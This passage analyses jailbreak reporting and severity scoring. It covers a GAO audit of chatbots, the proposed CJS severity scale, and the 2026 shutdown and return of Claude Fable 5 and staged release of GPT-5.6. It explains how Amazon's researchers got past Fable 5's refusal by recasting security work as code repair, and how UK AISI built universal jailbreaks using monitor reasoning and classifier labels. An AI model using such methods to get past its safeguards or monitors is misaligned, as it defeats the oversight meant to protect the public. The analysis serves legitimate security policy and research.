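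The GAO's report, dated October 16 and released on November 18, made no recommendations. Kevin Walsh of the GAO explained in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* that the GAO normally recommends how federal agencies can solve a problem, but in this report it reviewed private companies' platforms. The report may still lead to action, because Hassan is about to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and is considering stricter testing requirements.

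The audit was less useful as a report to the developers. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes an October letter, written months after the tests, in which Anthropic asked the GAO for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results.

### What a checker has to establish

A checker needs to know whether the finder tested the same version of the product, whether the jailbreak works repeatedly, what it lets a user do, and whether weaker tools would let them do the same. The GAO audit shows that each of these can easily remain unclear.

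One product name can cover several models, modes and settings, which people can use through a website, a programming interface or another company's software. The safeguards may differ in each case. SpaceXAI told the GAO that it moderates accounts differently and treats paid American ones, like those the investigators used, as lower risk. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. That is encouraging about Astra, but it doesn't show why the older model failed or what Astra would do if an attacker adapted the prompts to it.

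Repeatability is harder to establish for a model than for other software, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten, a checker who tries it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it work. The checker would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A developer that tries a prompt a few times and closes the report may therefore dismiss a real jailbreak. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* describes one solution, from a reporting trial at the hacker convention DEF CON 32. The organisers paid for reports that included a set of test results, so that reviewers could see how often the model failed.

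The checker then has to work out what the jailbreak lets users get from the model. *SceneJailEval* (2025) points out that many automated evaluators report only whether the model complied, not how severe the output is. Experts have to read the output because a confident answer may be wrong or too vague to use, but they can't safely test everything. The checker should also try the same technique on other forbidden requests to tell whether the jailbreak is narrow or universal.

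The last comparison is with what an attacker could do without the model. FedScoop reports that Anthropic criticised the GAO for having no such baseline, which left the GAO unable to say how much the chatbots had added. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. This is a fair answer, since Hassan had asked only how people could misuse the products, but it means a government can't use the audit to judge how urgently to act.

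### From software scores to jailbreak levels

Software security has a shared scale for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba discovered it on November 24, 2021, and it received the maximum score of 10, according to IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?*.

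A high score doesn't mean that anyone is exploiting the flaw. Defenders therefore also consult the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws with confirmed attacks, and a separate system that estimates the chance of an attack in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework that considers more of the circumstances. Timing also matters, because attacks can begin on or before the day a flaw is disclosed. This happened with about 23% of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reproduced in The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws*.

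There appears to be no comparable public list of jailbreaks. Much of the evidence that people are using a jailbreak is in the developer's private logs, and an open-weight model running on someone else's computer may have no logs.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is modelled on CVSS, and Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic wrote that a shared standard would help developers sort new findings and describe the risk consistently to governments. The scale runs from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical), and graders score each jailbreak on four axes.

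| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | Existing tools do as much | Expert-level output, or a large time saving for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
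| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the axis scores work in the same way, adding them amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, such as the size of the gain and the number of tasks. Zero gain would make a product zero but not a sum, so a useless jailbreak could still score points for being broad, easy and public. Scoring therefore stops if capability gain is zero, and the finding is graded CJS-0.

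Graders can raise the provisional level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They can raise it for a single output that is serious in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak that produced it is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unrepaired findings.

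*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's worked examples. Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a prompt that yields a database attack found in common tutorials.

Anthropic also uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's grade depends on the date. In its hypothetical example, a jailbreak leads a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model is assumed to be able to find it. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak gets a severe grade. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so scoring stops at CJS-0. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, because CVSS rates the flaw itself, while a CJS level rates what a jailbreak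 adds.

### Who sets the baseline

Almost any forbidden answer looks serious unless it is compared with what the user could have found without the model. A chatbot that gives the location of an electrical substation, for example, may have revealed nothing that isn't on a public map. If a government treated every such answer as an emergency, it would withdraw useful models and leave attackers about as capable as before.

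However, the baseline rises with every new model. If each release let an attacker do 20% more than the one before (an invented figure), a jailbreak of any one model would look minor compared with what was already available, but after ten releases the attacker could do about six times as much.

A rising baseline sometimes reflects progress that helps defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body, notes that a capability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later. Log4Shell is an example, since the scanners that removed the capability gain also help defenders. But the gain also falls if a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The CJS score drops in both cases, even though in the second the attacker has another tool. A similar problem arises if the weaker models in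 the comparison give the dangerous answer only when they are jailbroken too, because each developer could then cite the others' unrepaired flaws as a reason not to worry about its own.

Graders could partly address this by scoring each jailbreak twice, once against the tools available now and once against those available on a fixed earlier date. The first score would show whether restricting this one model would do much good, and the second would show how much the danger had grown since that date.

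Another problem is that Anthropic proposed the scale as it brought Fable 5 back, after arguing that weaker models could reproduce what Amazon had reported. On the CJS scale, that argument leads directly to a low score for capability gain, the only axis that can end the scoring. The axis may still be right, but a company has an obvious interest in how strictly graders apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand red-teaming. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still support the CJS scale, and propose letting finders appeal to an independent expert.

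The floor is a weaker protection than it seems, because the developer's own graders may choose the four scores that produce it. A grader who wants a low result may be able to get one by giving a low score for capability gain, without lowering the final level. A jailbreak also scores lower on discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it secret, so a developer that binds finders to silence can get a lower grade for the same flaw. The lower grade makes sense as long as nobody else finds the technique, which the developer can't know.

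Resilient Cyber adds that the four axes leave out where the model is running. A jailbroken customer service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken model that controls a company's production systems. CVSS scores also leave this out, and most organisations never adjusted them to their own circumstances.

Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism, but it does not appear to have published a revised version since July. Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays for flaws in generative AI, uses a different scale. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains how 0DIN expanded this 0-to-10 score in March 2026. The score is based on standard tests of how much prohibited content a jailbroken model produces in areas such as illicit drugs and chemical threats. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* also treats a technique as riskier if people can reuse it for other kinds of content.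 The standard tests make results easier to compare over time, but the score doesn't depend on whether the user could have found the same material elsewhere. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bounty company Intigriti, favours grading by the worst outcome for the customer, including financial loss and brand damage. This approach suits a business buying a chatbot better than a government worried about public safety.

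The broadest rival is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit that sets widely used software security guidelines. It was at version 0.8 in the summer of 2026 and covers many kinds of AI flaw, with an initial focus on systems that act on their own. The newsletter Resilient Cyber suggests that a jailbreak scale belongs in this system, so that the companies whose models are being assessed don't own the standard. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of the OWASP project, but the other founding members include people from NIST, the NSA and several AI developers, including Anthropic. Such a group would be more credible than one company, though its members would still have to agree on which tools count as the baseline.

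## The restriction and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and switched it off for every customer that Friday night. Between the release and the shutdown, Amazon told the White House that its researchers could get past the model's safeguards. Amazon was an unlikely accuser because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in the company. Most of what outsiders know about that Friday comes from anonymous officials and people close to Anthropic, who contradict each other on how long the company had to respond and whether it refused to act.

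### Who knew about the jailbreak, and when

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government several times that it would launch Fable 5 on June 9, and that the government did not object. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic later went further and claimed the government had explicitly approved the release.

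Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak within two days of the launch. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, by presenting security work as routine code repair.

Why Amazon was testing the model is unclear. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report, Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, Nolan (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had acted on a request or on its own. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

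The White House learned of the jailbreak on Thursday, June 11. *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune article by Herrera and Nolan (2026), gives the fullest account. It reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up his researchers' finding on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

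Nobody has said publicly when Anthropic found out about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified" the company but give no date, and Fortune (2026) mentions reports that Amazon went to Anthropic before it went to the White House. This is the most important gap in the timeline because the date determines how long Anthropic had to study the jailbreak before officials called. It had two days if Amazon told it on Wednesday, but less than one if Amazon told it late on Thursday.

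### The hours of June 12

All times below are Eastern. The time of the Commerce Department's letter comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night. The last time comes from a log published by the programmer Willison (2026), whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute.

| Time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
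| Early Friday | Officials talk to Anthropic for hours and fail to persuade it to withdraw the model | An official, in Axios |
| Morning | Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet about the model | Officials, in Cai and Haslett |
| About noon | Officials first ask for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is on the phone within 75 minutes | A person close to Anthropic, in Cai and Haslett |
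| 1:00 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering | Willison |

Officials described a long effort to persuade Anthropic. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal and other outlets, puts it at nearly 24 hours. Anthropic can't have had that long, because Cai and Haslett report that officials tried to reach Amodei only after their Friday morning meeting. The figure roughly matches the time the government took to get from Amazon's warning, which Jassy raised on Thursday, to a legal order.

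The accounts of Friday morning are harder to reconcile. Anthropic offered to have other senior leaders speak with officials while Amodei was unavailable, so those conversations may have gone on for hours before anyone mentioned a deadline. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that before the 90-minute warning, the government had given no sign that it saw a national security threat. Neither side seems to have published a record of the calls.

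The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter, but Axios and Fortune both place the deadline before the letter. On Anthropic's account, the company had a little over four hours between the first demand and the order, and it took more than four and a half hours after the order to cut off access. On the officials' account, it had most of the working day before the letter came.

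Either way, Anthropic probably could not have produced a tested fix in time. Officials had asked the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and only withdrawal was realistic that Friday. The classifier Anthropic eventually trained against the jailbreak came more than two weeks later, although negotiations with the government took up some of that time.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

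Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence for any export or transfer of the models to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", meaning that giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to another country. The letter did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off.

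The order barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States, so blocking users by location would not have been enough. It applied to a Canadian programmer in California, for example, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for violating it, so Anthropic disabled both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

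With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have verified its customers and reopened Fable 5 to Americans. But many of those customers are businesses with foreign staff, and Anthropic would have had to make each business block those employees from using the model. Mythos 5 had the same problem, even though only a small group of vetted organisations used it. When Lutnick restored access for some of them two weeks later, he had to exempt their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's.

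The global shutdown probably didn't surprise the government. Officials had spent the afternoon asking for both models to be withdrawn, and the letter had that effect. A private company can't usually sort millions of users by citizenship in an evening, and the department that enforces export rules would have known this. However, there is no direct evidence of what officials intended, and none of them has said publicly that the foreign-national wording was meant to bring about a complete withdrawal.

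The order affected allies as much as adversaries. Anthropic already barred users in China. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that others can shut off infrastructure they control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

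### The government's case

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public because of their hacking ability, then sold access to one, relying on safeguards to block that ability. If the safeguards failed, anyone with an account would have something close to Mythos 5. A company trusted by both sides had got past them within two days. Even if its researchers had obtained nothing alarming, this mattered a great deal to officials because a more hostile user might go further than a demonstration.

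A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had also looked at Amazon's findings, and that officials felt they had "proof". What the agency checked is not public. It may have confirmed that the technique worked, which Anthropic accepts, or that the technique gave attackers something new, which Anthropic denies.

One official told Axios that the government restricted only one company because no other model on the market had reached the level set by Mythos. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

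Administration officials also criticized Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first said the jailbreak was "not a real issue". The source said none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Senior officials called the export controls a last resort.

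A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the problem. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a surviving reprint of the Politico report, gives a more specific account, in which Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Officials who thought they faced an emergency could reasonably have taken that for a refusal. The account supports the claim that Anthropic would not withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon, but not the claim that it would not repair the model.

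Some of the other accusations are weaker. One official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic acknowledged this at launch, and the same is true of every developer. Officials also accused the company of failing to "honor" the executive order of June 2. The order's framework for early access was voluntary, and officials did not finish it until August, so it is hard to see what Anthropic could have violated ten days after the signing.

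### The reasons that had nothing to do with Fable 5

A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5's users, so they did not need a jailbreak.

The letter's stated reason fits Mythos 5 better. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. This concern is about who has access, and officials had held it for weeks. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to get the earlier Mythos model, and that the administration had approved the list. Anthropic later told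 officials it had added about 50 more.

One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The White House threatened export controls over it, according to Axios. Anthropic's side says it cut the firm off quickly when the government asked, without needing a threat. The Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's launch. Amazon's warning seems to have given officials a reason for the export controls that some of them already wanted.

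Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a more serious but less well-supported allegation. One person familiar with the matter said the White House acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It is unclear how officials came to suspect this. Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject in their conversations.

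Critics suspected that hostility to Anthropic motivated the restriction. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. Officials say the two disputes are unrelated. There isn't enough public evidence to settle this. Officials could have had a real security concern and also been hostile to the company, and the contract dispute would have made them less willing to give Anthropic the time it asked for.

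### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's first defense of its safeguards was the amount of testing they had withstood. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported more than 1,000 hours of testing by launch. On June 12, the company said the total was thousands of hours and that testing had still not produced a universal jailbreak.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Anthropic was careless, but it doesn't answer Amazon's report, because nobody claimed that Amazon had found a universal jailbreak. Amodei himself argued to officials by phone that this jailbreak was specific and did not carry the risk of a broad one.

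The company's better argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. By June 30 it had run more tests, which it described in *Redeploying Fable 5*. Many less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much smaller than Fable 5.

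Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only requests within the safety margin, which were probably harmless. It also complained about the evidence. The letter did not specify the security concern, and by the night of the shutdown the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company had to work out which report had led to the order.

The tests on weaker models are Anthropic's own, and later accounts that mention the result, including Spencer Fane's, take it from the company. It is plausible all the same. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine completely with ransomware. (This helps Anthropic less than it seems to. It suggests that withdrawing Fable 5 left attackers with other options, but also that the safeguards on Anthropic's older models were letting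 through something the company prohibits.)

### What outside experts made of the report

Anthropic privately gave the Amazon researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris and asked for her opinion. Moussouris founded Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Anthropic was not paying her.

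In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but the researchers then got what they wanted by rewording the request and taking several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a jailbreak, because defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and write a test that confirms the fix. In her view, nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

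Moussouris is probably right about the work, but the episode probably was a jailbreak. Fable 5 had refused the first request, so Anthropic had evidently meant to block that kind of help, and the second request got past the block. Anthropic treats the episode as a minor jailbreak. Moussouris still has a strong case that the company should not have blocked such requests in the first place.

Her description of the test material also shows a limit of Anthropic's argument. Researchers use known and planted flaws because they can check the answers, but such flaws may be easy to find, in which case weak and strong models will get the same score. Haiku 4.5 could match Fable 5 on Amazon's examples, which shows that Amazon had not demonstrated any capability gain, but not what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the same technique on difficult code with unknown flaws. The government would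 have learned far more from comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on such code than it did from Amazon's paper. If the NSA or CAISI made that comparison, neither appears to have published the result.

The paper revealed a weakness in the safeguards, but exploiting it had not yet produced anything valuable. That is a reason to fix the weakness quickly and find out how extensive it is. It is much weaker support for an emergency order, unless officials had other, undisclosed evidence.

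Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, led an open letter on June 14 asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. Spencer Fane counts more than 80 cybersecurity executives among the signatories, while SC Media headlined its report *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, and that attackers could get similar help from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the open Chinese model Kimi.

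The number of people who signed the letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper. They did know a good deal about what weaker models can do and what defenders need. The letter described models of the Mythos class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model and that only the safeguards make Fable 5 ordinary in this respect. If Stamos and his colleagues were right, the safeguards mattered less than either Anthropic or the government believed.

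### The negotiations and the partial return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and the Commerce Department planned to meet three of them on Monday. Sacks wrote that weekend that the issue "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could get past. Anthropic could not have promised that, since it had said at launch that such safeguards were probably impossible. By Thursday, June 18, according to Politico, the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

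On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off. (On the same day OpenAI began its own restricted release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request.)

The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the aim was to control who used the technology, because the government could approve a list of organisations but not the general public. The restriction also left infrastructure operators, the customers with perhaps the most to lose from a cyberattack, without a tool that Anthropic had given them for defence for two weeks.

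Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It had switched the model off more than 18 days earlier, less than four days after releasing it. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

### The terms of the settlement

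Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a different technique, or this one after an attacker had adapted it to the new classifier.

The repair caused more false alarms on harmless coding requests, as Moussouris had predicted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that customers had already complained about the old classifiers. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags. After the return, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails", arguing that the bugs remain in the software whether or not a model is allowed to find them. Opus 4.8, which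 now answers the blocked requests, was one of the models that Anthropic had found able to identify the same vulnerabilities. If that finding is correct, the repair mostly changed which model identifies them.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers described both the original and the repaired safeguards as "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published this assessment, so outsiders have only Anthropic's summary, which omits the number of hours and the methods. If the summary is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, because the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led it to act. Strong safeguards can still have a narrow gap, so the assessment is compatible with the government's judgment, but it makes it harder to argue that Anthropic had released a poorly protected model.

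Lutnick set out the formal terms in a letter of June 30. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW, citing Reuters. These promises are general, and Spencer Fane notes that their specific terms remain undisclosed.

Anthropic made more concrete commitments in its own announcement. It promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It would notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share each new safeguard so that officials could test it independently. It also promised computing power for government testing and research, and advance copies of its reports on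 misuse.

Anthropic also made promises in response to the charge that it had been slow to take Amazon's finding seriously. A new team would monitor the jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic would start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It would grade jailbreaks on its draft severity scale, which does not bind the government.

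Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or "should circumstances change", so Anthropic could face the requirement again even if it kept them all. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for that decision and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm also observes that the commitments bind only Anthropic, which leaves other developers to guess what the government expects of them.

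Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. American law had not required anyone to approve the model before its launch on June 9, but after June 12 Fable 5 could not in practice return without the government's agreement.

Anthropic had objected to the process the government used more than to its power to block a model. On the night of the shutdown, the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It repeated the call for regulation on June 30, though it had just accepted a private deal. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company released upgraded versions of both models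 with adjusted safeguards on September 1. Fable 5.1 went to the general public, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners.

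## The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. It limited the release to about 20 companies at the US government's request. OpenAI opened the model to the public on July 9, although UK AISI had by then found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing. Anthropic had just lost more than two weeks of sales over a jailbreak it described as narrow.

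GPT-5.6 comes in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol is the most capable, and outside testers concentrated on it.

### From a limited preview to a public launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to limit the release to the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The Information reports that Altman told staff that agreeing was the best way to get the model to everyone quickly.

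OpenAI complied but objected, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. The company also wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, but Axios reports that the government approved the partners, which, if true, gave officials a veto over OpenAI's customers.

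During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced the launch that night. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

As the official said, the June order did not require OpenAI to wait. In practice, however, OpenAI was close to needing permission. The Commerce Department had just taken a competitor's product off the market in one evening, and OpenAI had said that the government supported a wider launch unless the extra testing raised concerns.

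The preview gave testers almost two more weeks, but it was a poor test of what would happen after a public launch. OpenAI wanted to find out whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, and the 20 companies in the preview could help with that. They were much less likely to find jailbreaks. A business partner may attack a supplier's safeguards, as Amazon did with Fable 5, but 20 partners can't match the number and variety of people who try once a model is public.

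### What UK AISI found

GPT-5.6 has several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier flags conversations about hacking or biology, and a second AI system then reasons about each flagged conversation and can block the answer. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while the model is generating it.

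UK AISI attacked these safeguards over several rounds and reported jailbreaks to OpenAI, which then tried to fix them. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the public launch. Some kept working throughout long tasks in which the model searches for software flaws and develops ways to exploit them. UK AISI often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and jailbreaking did not seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI does not give the number of rounds or the results of each, and UK AISI does not appear to have published its own account.

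Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the second system's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it applied, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Such feedback can make a search much faster. For example, someone guessing a four-digit combination may need 10,000 tries, but no more than 40 if the lock shows whether each digit is right. "Within hours" is therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take.

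By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. It makes a stronger claim about the findings of four private red-teaming firms, which had similar access from June 3, saying it had mitigated all of them. OpenAI reports no test in which UK AISI confirmed that the final fixes worked. UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

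That expectation seems reasonable, since OpenAI was making repairs between rounds and UK AISI kept finding new universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's own measurements also suggest that the repairs were specific. It tests its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of dangerous cyber conversations. The system caught 81.6% of them in OpenAI's June system card and 80.6% in the July one, so it had not become better at recognising cyber misuse in general. (The set was not designed to measure resistance to jailbreaks, which may have improved anyway.)

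OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks while the safeguards were on. After repairs, it solved none with the same jailbreak. This result, like the 99% figure for Fable 5's new classifier, applies to one known attack.

The June card described the automated search but had no section on outside jailbreak testing, so the public learned of UK AISI's results only once the model was on general release. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April with a repair that UK AISI had been unable to check, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. The public still depended on OpenAI for the GPT-5.6 results, but these results are more credible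 because they are unflattering to the company.

There is some independent evidence that the safeguards were good by the standards of the time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Fable 5, by then repaired, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost less than about $14,000, though that is not much money for a criminal group. These results don't contradict UK AISI's, because its testers could see far more of the system.

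### The two cases compared

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaw | Amazon's researchers | UK AISI |
| When | Within two days after public release | Before public release |
| Breadth | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Universal for cyber misuse |
| Tools at hand | Reworded requests and manual steps; no privileged access reported | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording and live classifier labels |
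| Government action | Export-control order | Request for a limited preview |
| Restricted access | More than 18 days, with no customers | 13 days, with about 20 companies at the start |

The delay was more disruptive for Anthropic than the difference in days suggests, because Anthropic had to withdraw a product people were already using. Most of OpenAI's customers kept using GPT-5.5 for two more weeks.

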